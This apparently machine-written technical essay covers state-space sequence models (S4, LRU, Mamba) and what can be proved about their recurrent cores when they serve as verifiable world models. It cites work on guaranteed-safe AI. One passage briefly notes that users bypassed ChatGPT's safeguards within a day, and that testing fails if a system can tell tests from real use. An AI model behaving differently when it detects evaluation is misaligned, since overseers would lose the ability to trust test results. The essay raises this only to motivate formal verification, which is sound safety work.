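# Linear state-space cores (S4, Mamba, LRU) and the verification of learned world models

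## Recurrent state, eigenvalues and what it means to verify a world model

A recurrent model reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the current input. In a state-space model (SSM) this update is linear in the state, meaning that the model multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a term for the input. S4, the linear recurrent unit (LRU) and Mamba, designs from 2022 and 2023, are well-known examples.

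Engineers adopted state-space models (SSMs) mainly for their speed on long sequences. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) compares them with transformers and classical recurrent neural networks. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, compares every item with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. It also stores a cache that grows with the sequence. A classical recurrent network keeps a fixed-size state but trains slowly and loses distant information. An SSM also keeps a fixed-size state, and its computation grows only in proportion to the sequence length.

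Linearity may also be useful for verification. A few numbers in the weights, the eigenvalues, determine much of what a linear recurrence can do, which is attractive to anyone who wants to prove something about a learned system. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Is a world model with a linear recurrence easier to verify than one built on a nonlinear recurrent network or a transformer?

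### The linear recurrence

The smallest case has a single number for its state:

x′ = ax + bu

In the recurrence x′ = ax + bu, x is the current state, u the input, x′ the next state, and a and b are fixed weights. If a = 0.9, b = 1 and the state starts at zero, an input pulse of size 1 followed by zeros produces the states 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. About a tenth of the pulse remains after 22 steps. With a = 0.99, this decay takes about 230 steps. With a = 1 the pulse stays forever, and with a = 1.1 it doubles roughly every seven steps. If a is negative, the state changes sign at each step, and its magnitude is still multiplied by |a|.

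With the input held at 1 and a = 0.9, the state climbs through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 towards 10, which the update leaves unchanged because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. A state that the update maps to itself is a fixed point. It is stable if nearby states move towards it and unstable if they move away. Unless a = 1, each constant input u has exactly one fixed point, bu/(1 − a), and when |a| is below 1 the state converges to it from every starting value.

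When the state contains many numbers, a and b become matrices: x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where k counts the steps. The matrix A mixes the entries of the state, but along certain directions it only stretches or shrinks the state. If Av = λv for some nonzero v, then v is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) has eigenvalue 0.9 along (1, 0) and 0.5 along (5, −4). Any starting state is a sum of multiples of these two vectors, so the recurrence splits into two scalar ones, one shrinking by a tenth at each step and the other by half. Eigenvalues may be complex, and then the state spirals. The set of eigenvalues is the spectrum, and the largest absolute value in it is the spectral radius, here 0.9. If the spectral radius is below 1, the effect of any starting state dies away.

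The spectral radius determines the state's long-run behavior, but it does not limit how large the state gets on the way. Changing the 0.5 in the top row of that matrix to 10 leaves the eigenvalues the same, but from the start (0, 1) the first entry now climbs to 15.1 in three steps before it decays. A diagonal matrix cannot do this, because each entry of the state follows its own scalar recurrence, multiplied at each step by the eigenvalue in its row of the diagonal. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024), an overview written for control engineers, reports that most SSMs use a diagonal matrix.

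However, as Amo Alonso and colleagues explain, a model remembers distant inputs only if its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1 but very close to it. Eigenvalues this close to 1 loosen the bound on the state. With b = 1, a between 0 and 1, and inputs no larger than 1 in absolute value, the scalar state started from zero stays within 1/(1 − a) of zero. That bound is 10 for a = 0.9, 100 for a = 0.99 and 1,000 for a = 0.999. A model with a long memory can therefore be provably stable but have a bound too loose to be useful.

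### Why a nonlinear network is harder to read

A classical recurrent network passes its mixed state through a squashing function at every step. A one-number version is x′ = tanh(2x), where tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. Near zero the update roughly doubles the state. Without tanh the state would keep doubling, but tanh keeps it within the range. The update has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones near 0.957 and −0.957. A nonzero state approaches the stable point that has the same sign. Finding these points requires solving x = tanh(2x) numerically, which is easy for one unit, but with a thousand units nobody knows beforehand how many solutions to look for.

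The usual way to find and analyse a network's fixed points comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). They write F(x) for the velocity of the network's state at x and numerically minimise q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is zero exactly at the fixed points. Because q has many local minima, the search must start from many places, typically states that the network visits while doing its task. They then replace the network with its best linear approximation around each point found and compute the eigenvalues. In a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three independent bits, 600 starts led to 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction each, which move the network from one memory to another when a bit flips. The last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

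This is a good explanation of how the network works, but it is not a proof, because the procedure doesn't rule out a twenty-seventh fixed point. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), a related approximate search fails to find all 17 fixed points of a 128-unit network. The paper's method guarantees a complete list with a fixed amount of computation, but only for networks with piecewise-linear units and low-rank weight matrices. Everyday practice is less rigorous. The search in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting points for each pattern of activity and accepts a fixed point when the squared speed falls below 10⁻¹⁰.

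Even a complete list of fixed points would not explain the dynamics between them. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that a linear approximation holds only in a region without a second isolated fixed point, a cycle or chaos, so it cannot describe how the network moves from one to another. They instead fit a small nonlinear model to the network's slow dynamics. For a 100-unit network that makes decisions, a polynomial in one variable reproduced the full trajectories with an average error of about 3%. The compression is impressive, but fitting a model to simulated runs does not bound its error on other runs.

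Marraffa and colleagues also note that linear models are easy to interpret but cannot have several coexisting attractors. A linear recurrence with spectral radius below 1 has one resting state for each constant input, so it could not hold the eight memories of the three-bit network as eight stable points. If a model with a linear core does have those eight stable points, something outside the core must be responsible.

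### Proving safety against a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the case for proofs about world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which groups several earlier proposals under one name. Their scheme has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that, relative to the model, proves that the system meets the specification or at least gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

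A verifier needs a world model to check for harm, because harm depends on outcomes. Without one, it can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs. For example, it could show that a medical controller never orders more than a certain dose. To show that the dose injures nobody, it needs a model of how doses affect patients.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not think testing can replace such proofs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is also reliable only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test, and they don't if a system can tell the two apart. A proof is limited by how well the model matches reality. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

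"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0, no model at all, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1. Levels 2 to 4 require causal models that people can test or audit, or models proved to be faithful abstractions of physics. Most neural world models are at Level 1. A linear recurrence might make the black box easier to bound, but it would not by itself raise the model's level, because the entries of the state would still have no meaning that a person could check.

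ARIA, a British public research funder, runs a programme in this spirit with a budget of £59m (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, which made a dedicated team for training specialised AI seem much less valuable. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), redirects £18m to verification tools and calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now concentrates on verified software and computer-controlled physical systems, and it ends in 2027.

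A closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be possible, so Ammann favours compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks at every step and so forces the system to settle. For the recurrence x′ = 0.9x, x² is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies it by 0.81. Every linear recurrence with spectral radius below 1 has a quadratic Lyapunov function, which a computer can find by solving a set of linear equations. Finding one for a nonlinear network requires a search, often by training a second network. In both cases the aim is a certificate, a computed bound that provably holds for every input in a stated set.

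### Five questions for a verifier

Amo Alonso and colleagues see in linear systems theory "ample opportunities to provide explainability" to large models. Put as strongly as possible, the claim concerns the recurrent core, the part of a layer that updates the stored state, without the encoder, gates and output layers around it. If the core is linear, then the questions that a verifier most needs to ask have exact answers, which a computer can work out from the weights, for all inputs at once, without searching or sampling. There are five of them:

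1. Does the state stay bounded as long as the inputs do?
2. Does the state forget, so that two runs with different starts and the same inputs come together?
3. How far can a bounded change in the inputs move the state or the output?
4. Can the state ever reach a given condition, such as a predicted temperature above a danger line?
5. Do the answers survive when the model's predictions come back to it as inputs?

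For a core with fixed matrices, the claim holds very well for boundedness, forgetting and sensitivity. In the earlier example, a = 0.9 and b = 1. If the state starts at zero and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the state can get arbitrarily close to 10 or −10 but never reach either. The reachable set, which contains every state the system can produce from those inputs, is therefore exactly the open interval from −10 to 10. Two runs given the same inputs move closer together at every step, a property called contraction. The inputs cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, leaving a gap that shrinks by a tenth at each step. Changing each input by at most 0.01 moves the state by less than 0.1. This factor of 10 is the gain, the largest ratio of output size to input size over all input sequences, where the output is the state and size is the largest absolute value in a sequence.

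A tanh network like the one above has a bounded state by construction, so the linear core has no advantage over it in boundedness. But the tanh network may not forget its starting state. For example, two runs of x′ = tanh(2x) that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end up about 1.9 apart. A designer can guarantee forgetting by forcing the update to shrink all distances by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such an update has a single fixed point and converges to it from any starting state. *Fixed-Point RNNs* (2025) relies on this theorem to guarantee that an iterated layer settles. The condition is sufficient for forgetting but not necessary.

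Deciding whether the state ever reaches a given condition is harder, even for a purely linear core. With the input switched off, the values of a fixed weighted sum of the state's entries over time form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier terms, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The Skolem Problem is to decide whether such a sequence contains a zero. Mathematicians have an algorithm when each term depends on at most four earlier ones. For five or more, the problem was still open in September 2026, according to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), and the SSMs that Amo Alonso and colleagues compare have 64 or more entries in the state. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Positivity Problem as open too.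 That problem is to decide whether all the terms are non-negative, which for a verifier means deciding whether a prediction stays on the safe side of a threshold forever. A small spectral radius does not help with exact zeros, because halving A halves every eigenvalue and leaves each zero where it was. It does help to have a margin between the threshold and the value the sum approaches. If the sum decays towards 0 and the threshold is 0.5, then after some computable number of steps the sum can no longer cross it, and a computer can check the earlier steps one by one.

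The core is also only part of the model. Amo Alonso and colleagues use "scaffolding" for the operations around it, which include nonlinear processing before and after the recurrence, repeated in stacked layers (six in typical small benchmark models). In Mamba, the input also changes the coefficients of the core. These additions matter most when a world model plans by performing a rollout, in which its own predictions become its next inputs. For example, if the core is x′ = 0.9x + u and the prediction fed back as u is 0.2x, the loop becomes x′ = 1.1x, which is unstable even though the core is stable. When the output layer is linear, as it is here, one can still compute the new eigenvalue. If the output layer instead contains a squashing function, so that u = 0.2 tanh(x), the loop has three fixed points, an unstable one at 0 and stable ones near 1.915 and −1.915, whereas the core on its own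 has only one.

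## S4 and the linear recurrent unit: a fixed linear core

S4 and the LRU have a time-invariant core, a linear recurrence whose matrices stay the same at every step. This is the easiest case for a verifier because the eigenvalues are fixed once training ends. S4 converts a differential equation into a recurrence, while the LRU stores the recurrence's eigenvalues directly. This difference matters for verification because training could make the first version of S4 unstable, but an LRU core is stable whatever its weights.

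### From a differential equation to a recurrence

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, treat the input sequence as samples of a continuous signal u(t). The state x(t) and the output y(t) follow

dx/dt = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t)

plus an optional direct path from input to output, which plays no part in the memory. With a single number for the state, the equation is dx/dt = ax + bu. Without input, its solution is x(0)·exp(at), which dies away if a has a negative real part.

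A computer needs the state only at separate moments, a time Δ apart. This positive step size is the core's timescale. The zero-order-hold method assumes that the input keeps its value between two samples. Solving the equation over one interval then gives

x(k+1) = exp(aΔ)·x(k) + ((exp(aΔ) − 1)/a)·b·u(k)

and the result is exact if the input really is constant in between. For a = −0.5, b = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the recurrence is roughly x(k+1) = 0.951x(k) + 0.098u(k). S4 itself uses a different rule, the bilinear method, which replaces exp(aΔ) by (1 + aΔ/2)/(1 − aΔ/2). In this example the two agree to four decimal places. Under both rules, a negative real part in the differential equation becomes an eigenvalue with absolute value below 1 in the recurrence.

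The timescale Δ sets how much the state forgets at each step. With Δ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same a gives an eigenvalue of 0.995. The eigenvalues of the recurrence depend heavily on Δ, as *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) points out, and training adjusts Δ along with the other weights.

The conversion also loses information. Adding 2π/Δ to the imaginary part of a leaves exp(aΔ) unchanged, so a fast oscillation in the differential equation can become a slow one in the recurrence. Bonassi, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models*, trained S4 and a diagonal variant called S5 on data from an electronic circuit, and each learned at least one eigenvalue beyond the limit where this happens. This doesn't harm the recurrence, but the model may behave differently if someone later runs it at another sampling rate.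 A verifier should therefore analyze the recurrence that will be run, and repeat the analysis if Δ changes.

### HiPPO and its eigenvectors

This kind of core learns badly when the matrix A starts out random, so S4 starts training from a matrix taken from *HiPPO* (2020). For a state of three numbers, its rows are (−1, 0, 0), (−√3, −2, 0) and (−√5, −√15, −3). In general, with rows and columns numbered from 0, the diagonal entry in row n is −(n+1), the entry in row n and an earlier column k is −√((2n+1)(2k+1)), and every entry above the diagonal is zero.

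With the HiPPO matrix, the entries of the state are the coefficients of a polynomial summary of the input so far. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) show in *How to Train Your HiPPO* that this summary is built from Legendre polynomials, which are mutually orthogonal, with time warped exponentially so that the more distant past is kept in less detail. In a predecessor of S4, replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60% to 98% at classifying handwritten digits read one pixel at a time.

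The HiPPO matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −1, −2, …, −N. In exact arithmetic, diagonalising the matrix splits the recurrence into N scalar ones that can be analysed separately. This fails in floating-point arithmetic because the eigenvector matrix has entries as large as about 2^(4N/3). For 64 states that is roughly 5 × 10²⁵, while double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits. *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization* (2023) avoids this by slightly perturbing the matrix before diagonalising it.

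S4 instead writes the HiPPO matrix as S − PPᵀ, where P is a single column and S is −½ times the identity plus a skew-symmetric matrix. S has perpendicular eigenvectors, so diagonalising it causes no numerical trouble. S4 therefore stores a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one correction, which keeps the computation fast.

With the correction, however, the eigenvalues can no longer be read off the diagonal part, and training can push them into the unstable region. *It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models* (2022) reports that S4's matrices generally did become unstable during training. The problem did not show up in training because S4 computes the whole output sequence at once during that phase, as a convolution of the input with a fixed list of weights. It matters when the model generates audio sample by sample and has to apply the recurrence thousands of times. The remedy is to force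 the correction into the form −pp*, where p* is the conjugate transpose of p. The whole matrix is then stable for every p if the diagonal entries have negative real parts. The audio models left the diagonal part unconstrained and still ended up stable, but a verifier would have to check this for each trained model.

### Diagonal cores and the LRU

Ankit Gupta found by experiment that S4 works nearly as well without the rank-one correction. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explained this by proving that, as the number of states grows, the response of S alone, with the input weights halved, approaches that of the full HiPPO matrix. The paper's diagonal model, S4D, starts with eigenvalues that all have real part −½ and differ only in frequency. In the simplest version they are −½ + iπn for n = 0, 1, 2, ….

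Restricting the core to a diagonal matrix loses little expressiveness in theory, because almost every matrix becomes diagonal in suitable complex coordinates. The trained model can still be much less accurate. When Gu, Gupta and colleagues gave a diagonal core the real eigenvalues −1, −2, …, −N, exactly the spectrum of the HiPPO matrix, accuracy dropped by about 5 percentage points on images and 10 on speech. The spectrum determines stability and forgetting, but two cores with the same spectrum may learn very different things.

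S4D keeps its core stable by writing the real part of each eigenvalue as −exp(w), where w is a trained weight. This constraint lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.15 points on images and about 1 point on speech.

Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, dropped the differential equation altogether. Each eigenvalue of their LRU is

λ = exp(−exp(ν) + i·exp(φ))

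where ν and φ are trained weights. Its absolute value is exp(−exp(ν)) and its angle is exp(φ). Since exp(ν) is positive for every real ν, |λ| lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every possible weight value. The only exception comes from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic |λ| rounds to exactly 1 when ν falls below about −17.

Orvieto and colleagues developed the LRU by making a series of changes to an ordinary recurrent network and testing them on the Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with long inputs. Removing the tanh from the recurrence raised accuracy from 69.9% to 72.2% on images read pixel by pixel, and from 43.9% to 50.4% on nested list arithmetic. Switching to a complex diagonal matrix raised accuracy on the two tasks to 86.5% and 58.8%. Diagonal networks also trained about eight times as fast as dense ones with a conventional nonlinearity.

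On Pathfinder, where the model must tell whether a dashed path connects two circles, none of these versions learned anything. Writing λ in terms of magnitude and angle gave 65.4% accuracy, though the runs varied widely. Forcing |λ| below 1, which someone verifying the model would want anyway, raised accuracy to 93.5%. This constraint allowed training to start with eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude, which long memory needs. Without it, accuracy on images fell once the largest initial eigenvalues passed 0.9 in magnitude.

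The hardest task, Path-X, has sequences of 16,000 steps and also needed small initial angles and a factor γ that scales the input to each mode. If the inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1, the mean square of a mode's state approaches 1/(1 − |λ|²), which grows without limit as |λ| approaches 1. Setting γ = √(1 − |λ|²) at the start of training cancels this growth. With these changes, the LRU reached 94.2% on Path-X. Amo Alonso and colleagues list benchmark averages of 86.3% for the LRU, 86.1% for S4 and 53.7% for a transformer. Orvieto and colleagues concluded that HiPPO, while historically important, is not the main source of S4's success.

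### What one eigenvalue reveals

In a diagonal core each eigenvalue drives one entry of the state, called a mode, independently of the others. Unrolling its recurrence x(k+1) = λx(k) + bu(k) gives the state at every step in closed form:

x(k) = λᵏx(0) + b·[u(k−1) + λu(k−2) + … + λᵏ⁻¹u(0)]

For a constant input u, the bracket is a geometric series and the formula shrinks to

x(k) = x* + λᵏ(x(0) − x*), with x* = bu/(1 − λ)

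Here x* is the single fixed point for that input.

An LRU stores λ = 0.99·exp(iπ/10) as ν ≈ −4.60 and φ ≈ −1.16. S4D starts training with almost the same λ if n = 5 and Δ = 0.02. With b = 1 and a constant input of 1, the fixed point is about 0.60 + 3.15i, which is 3.2 from zero. The state's distance to the fixed point shrinks by 1% per step, so it halves in about 69 steps. The state also turns around the fixed point by 18 degrees per step, completing a rotation every 20 steps.

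If the input oscillates as u(k) = exp(iωk), then once the effect of the starting state has faded, the state oscillates at the same frequency with amplitude 1/|exp(iω) − λ|. The denominator is the distance in the complex plane between the eigenvalue λ and exp(iω), the point on the unit circle that corresponds to the input's frequency.

| Input | Distance from λ | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.311 | 3.2 |
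| Period of 20 steps | 0.010 | 100 |
| Period of 19 steps | 0.019 | 52 |
| Period of 10 steps | 0.311 | 3.2 |
| Period of 2 steps | 1.97 | 0.5 |

This mode is provably stable, but it amplifies an input at its resonant frequency a hundredfold. A constant input error of 0.01 moves the state by about 0.03, while an error of the same size that repeats every 20 steps can move it by as much as 1. Someone who tests the model only with constant or slowly changing inputs would measure a gain of about 3 and underestimate the worst case by a factor of 30. Knowing the eigenvalue λ gives the worst case without a search, because the peak gain is always 1/(1 − |λ|) and occurs at the frequency equal to the angle of λ.

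(Real signals complicate this slightly. A real wave is the sum of two complex ones that rotate in opposite directions, and the mode amplifies only one of them strongly. Layers with real outputs therefore pair each mode with its complex conjugate. The sum of the pair again amplifies a real wave of period 20 about a hundredfold.)

The LRU's input scaling lowers the peak but does not remove it. Here γ is about 0.14, so the gain falls to 0.45 for a constant input and to 14 at resonance. In general the scaled peak is √((1 + |λ|)/(1 − |λ|)), which grows without limit as |λ| approaches 1. γ and the input weights also remain free during training. A core that is stable by construction can therefore have any gain, and later designs add a separate mechanism to limit it.

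For a whole core with modes λ₁, λ₂, … and output weights c₁, c₂, …, the response at frequency ω is the sum of the terms cₙbₙ/(exp(iω) − λₙ). Resonances can reinforce or cancel one another, so the highest peak is hard to read directly from the formula, but standard algorithms from control theory compute it to any desired accuracy.

All these answers hold for the exact weights, and near the unit circle small errors in the weights have large effects. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call this the curse of memory. By their formula for independent random inputs, the state of a real linear mode has a typical sensitivity to changes in λ of about 16 at λ = 0.9 and about 500 at λ = 0.99. For a constant input of 1, the fixed point is 100 if λ = 0.99 and about 111 if λ = 0.991. If engineers round a model's weights to fewer digits after computing a certificate, they need to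 compute the certificate again.

### Stacking cores and nonlinear layers

Bonassi and colleagues describe S4 and its relatives as deep Wiener models. In control engineering, a Wiener model is a linear system followed by a static (memoryless) nonlinear function. An S4 or LRU network is a chain of these pairs, one per layer. The output of a nonlinear function never feeds back into an earlier linear system.

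Because the chain runs one way, some of the exact answers carry over to the whole network. Bonassi and colleagues prove that if every core is stable and every nonlinear function has a limited slope, the network is incrementally input-to-state stable: the gap between any two runs is at most a term that fades with time plus a term that depends on the largest difference between their inputs. For example, if two runs start from different states but receive the same inputs, the states of the first core converge, so its outputs converge too. The second core then receives converging inputs, so its states also converge, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

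Many LRU networks use gated layers, which multiply two signals, and the slope of a product has no global bound. The argument still works if the inputs are bounded, because the first core's state is then bounded, and a continuous function maps bounded signals to bounded signals and converging signals to converging ones.

The fixed point of a stack can also be calculated layer by layer. Suppose two cores x′ = 0.9x + 0.1u are connected in series with tanh between them. For a constant input of 1, the first core settles at 1, the tanh outputs 0.76, and the second core settles at 0.76. The same calculation works for any number of layers and gives the network's only fixed point for that input.

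A single stable linear core therefore cannot reproduce the eight resting states of Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network, and neither can a stack of such cores, whatever nonlinear functions are placed between them. While the input stays constant, any trace of the bits in such a network fades, however slowly. Storing the bits permanently requires something else, such as coefficients that depend on the input or predictions fed back as inputs.

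A linear core obeys superposition, meaning that doubling the input doubles the response, and the response to a sum of two inputs is the sum of the two responses. The two-core example does not obey superposition, since doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.76 to 0.96.

The frequency responses of the individual cores also no longer reliably predict the overall output. Suppose a sine wave of size 1 and period 60 passes through tanh. Tanh flattens the wave, which adds a small component of period 20, here of size 0.054. If the next core contains the resonant mode from above together with its conjugate, it amplifies this component to about 5.4, while its response at period 60 is only about 2.2. The strongest oscillation in the second core therefore has period 20, which was absent from the original sine wave, and neither core's frequency response predicts this on its own.

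The network has no single matrix whose eigenvalues describe its response. The eigenvalues of all the layers together still give the rates at which small disturbances die out near a resting state, because signals pass through the layers in only one direction. How large a disturbance becomes before it dies out depends on the nonlinear functions and the current input. A verifier can multiply the layers' gains to get a safe upper bound on the network's gain, but this bound is often loose. For example, two cores with a peak gain of 100 each, separated by a tanh, give a bound of 10,000, even if their resonances lie at different frequencies and no input produces a gain close to that.

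A model's stability is also no indication of its accuracy. In the circuit experiment of Bonassi and colleagues, four linear-core models (S4, two versions of S5 and an LRU) had typical errors between 0.73 and 0.81 millivolts on test inputs similar to the training data. Their errors rose to between 3.6 and 4.7 millivolts on the full test, which includes larger inputs than the training data. An LSTM, a widely used nonlinear recurrent network, had an error of 0.31 millivolts on the similar inputs and 4.0 millivolts on the full test. A partly physical model of the circuit had an error of 0.3 millivolts on the full test.

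### Removing states with a known error

Model order reduction, one practical use of the exact spectrum, replaces a linear system with a smaller one and bounds the difference between the two. It ranks the directions of the state by their Hankel singular values, which are large for directions that inputs can easily excite and the output clearly reflects. A single mode with input weight b and output weight c has the Hankel singular value |bc|/(1 − |λ|²). For a full diagonal core, the two matrices used to compute the ranking need only one division per entry.

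In the usual version, called balanced truncation, the error, measured as the peak gain of the difference between the original core and the reduced one, is at most twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values. The resonant mode from above, with b = c = 1, has a Hankel singular value of 50.25. Deleting it therefore causes an error of at most 100.5, which is close to the true error of 100.

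Forgione, Mejari and Piga (2024) applied such methods to LRU networks in *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models*. Their data came from a ground test of an F-16 aircraft, in which a shaker on the right wing vibrated the structure and sensors recorded the acceleration at three points. The networks had six layers with 100 states each. Forgione and colleagues counted how many states they could remove from every layer before the average fit on test data fell by 1%.

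After ordinary training, the best reduction method removed 43 of the 100 states. Adding a penalty on the sum of the Hankel singular values to the training objective raised this to 91, because training then concentrated the model's input-output behavior in a few directions of the state space. A penalty on the absolute values of the eigenvalues takes less computation and also allowed 91, but only if the reduction method replaced the removed states with their equilibrium values. Deleting even one mode outright failed, because deletion changes the response to constant inputs. The penalties reduced the fit by about one point.

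The bound applies only to each core separately, and the 1% for the whole network was measured on one test recording. Certifying an error bound for the whole network would require following each core's error through all the later nonlinear layers and multiplying their gains, which again gives a loose bound.

*AIRE-Prune* (2026) argues that balanced truncation destroys the diagonal form that makes these models fast, and prunes individual modes instead. Forgione and colleagues restore the diagonal form after truncation with another change of coordinates, but the resulting modes are not the ones learned in training.

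In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) reduce the cores during training instead of afterwards. On an image task, their LRU shrank from 384 states per layer to about 93 and reached 85.7% accuracy, against 86.5% for the full model. A model with about 93 states from the start reached only 81.8%. The approach relies on unimportant directions staying unimportant as training continues, which they observed but could not prove. They also tested the Hankel penalty on handwritten digits, where it performed much worse than the aircraft results suggest, slowing training more than tenfold and lowering accuracy even before any reduction.

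Balanced truncation needs a core with fixed matrices. For selective cores such as Mamba's, whose coefficients change with the input, Chahine and colleagues propose averaging the dynamics over the inputs and reducing the averaged core. The error bound then applies to that averaged core and not to the selective core the model uses.

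## Mamba: a diagonal core that the input changes

A time-invariant core treats every item in a sequence the same way, so it cannot store an important word and skip the filler around it. Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed Mamba in 2023 to remove this limit. In Mamba's selective core, the diagonal matrix A stays fixed after training, but the layer computes the timescale and the input and output weights from each item.

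### The selective cell

A Mamba layer splits its signal into many channels, each with a state of 16 numbers in the original models. Because A is diagonal, each number follows its own scalar recurrence, or cell. In continuous time, the state h of a cell follows

dh/dt = −λh + B_t·u_t

where u_t is the channel's input at step t and λ is now a positive decay rate, the absolute value of the cell's entry in A. The layer runs this equation for a time Δ_t with the input held constant, which gives

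h_t = exp(−λΔ_t)·h_{t−1} + ((1 − exp(−λΔ_t))/λ)·B_t·u_t

The layer computes a timescale Δ_t, two vectors B_t and C_t, and a gate from the input. All cells in a channel share Δ_t, which is softplus(z_t) = log(1 + exp(z_t)), where z_t is a weighted sum of the layer's current signals. The softplus keeps Δ_t positive. B_t sets how strongly the input writes to each cell, and C_t sets how strongly the output reads each cell. The gate then multiplies the result.

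With λ = 1, a timescale Δ of 3 keeps 5% of the old state, while a Δ of 0.01 keeps 99%. Hamdan, Pan and Cetin (2024) write in *Sparse Mamba* that a large Δ "resets the hidden state" and a small one retains it. Varying Δ in this way lets the core store a bit for a long time. Suppose that a pulse of 1 or −1 raises Δ to 5, and that between pulses the input is 0 and Δ is 0.0001. With λ = B = 1, each pulse overwrites the cell and leaves a state near 0.99 or −0.99, which is still about 0.9 or −0.9 after 1,000 steps without a pulse. A time-invariant core with the same slow decay would also keep 90% of all the older bits and add the new one to them.

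The bit eventually fades because Δ never reaches 0. In exact arithmetic, a stack of Mamba layers therefore has only one resting state for each constant input, as S4 and the LRU do.

Hamdan and colleagues also write that A is not always stable in Mamba-2, a faster successor to Mamba. That conflicts with how the models store A. In both versions the trained weight is the logarithm of λ, as Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) explain in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, so every entry of A is negative regardless of training.

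### Eigenvalues one step at a time

The factor Ā_t = exp(−λΔ_t) is the cell's eigenvalue at step t. The weights determine λ, but Δ_t depends on the input, so the weights alone do not determine Ā_t. For a known input, multiplying the factors of successive steps gives the share of the state that survives from one step to a later one. This share is exp(−λS), where S is the sum of the timescales Δ_t in between.

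The cell therefore behaves like a fixed linear system that always decays at the rate λ per unit of accumulated time S, but the input sets how much time passes at each step. If the input stays constant, every step has the same length and the cell is time-invariant. *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* (Honarpisheh, Bozdag and colleagues, 2025) studies how the largest real part among the eigenvalues of A affects stability in training and performance on new data. So the fixed spectrum still matters, even though it no longer gives the rate of forgetting per step.

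The map from inputs to states is not linear either. With λ = B = 1, z = u and a starting state of zero, the weight on the input is 1/(1 + exp(−u)). An input of 1 then produces a state of 0.73, and an input of 2 produces 1.76, more than twice as much. An input of −2 produces −0.24, while a linear system that maps 2 to 1.76 would give −1.76. In a real layer, B_t also depends on the input, which adds another product of two input-dependent terms.

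All of this nonlinearity arises because the input also sets Δ, B and C. If we fix the sequence of Δ, B and C recorded from one run and vary only u, the state depends linearly on u. A verifier can apply linear theory to any such recorded sequence, but has to account separately for how a different input changes the sequence.

### A bounded state without a fixed eigenvalue

Boundedness survives the change to a selective core, and the proof is short. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write c_t = B_t·u_t/λ for the cell's equilibrium, the value it would reach if the current input lasted forever. Substituting this into the recurrence gives

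h_t = Ā_t·h_{t−1} + (1 − Ā_t)·c_t, with Ā_t = exp(−λΔ_t)

Since λ and Δ_t are positive, Ā_t lies strictly between 0 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the equilibrium (a convex combination), whatever the input was. Now suppose that |h_{t−1}| ≤ M and |c_t| ≤ M. Then

|h_t| ≤ Ā_t·M + (1 − Ā_t)·M = M

and by induction the state never leaves the interval from −M to M if it starts there and every equilibrium lies there. Humphries and Midgley checked this argument in the proof assistant Isabelle.

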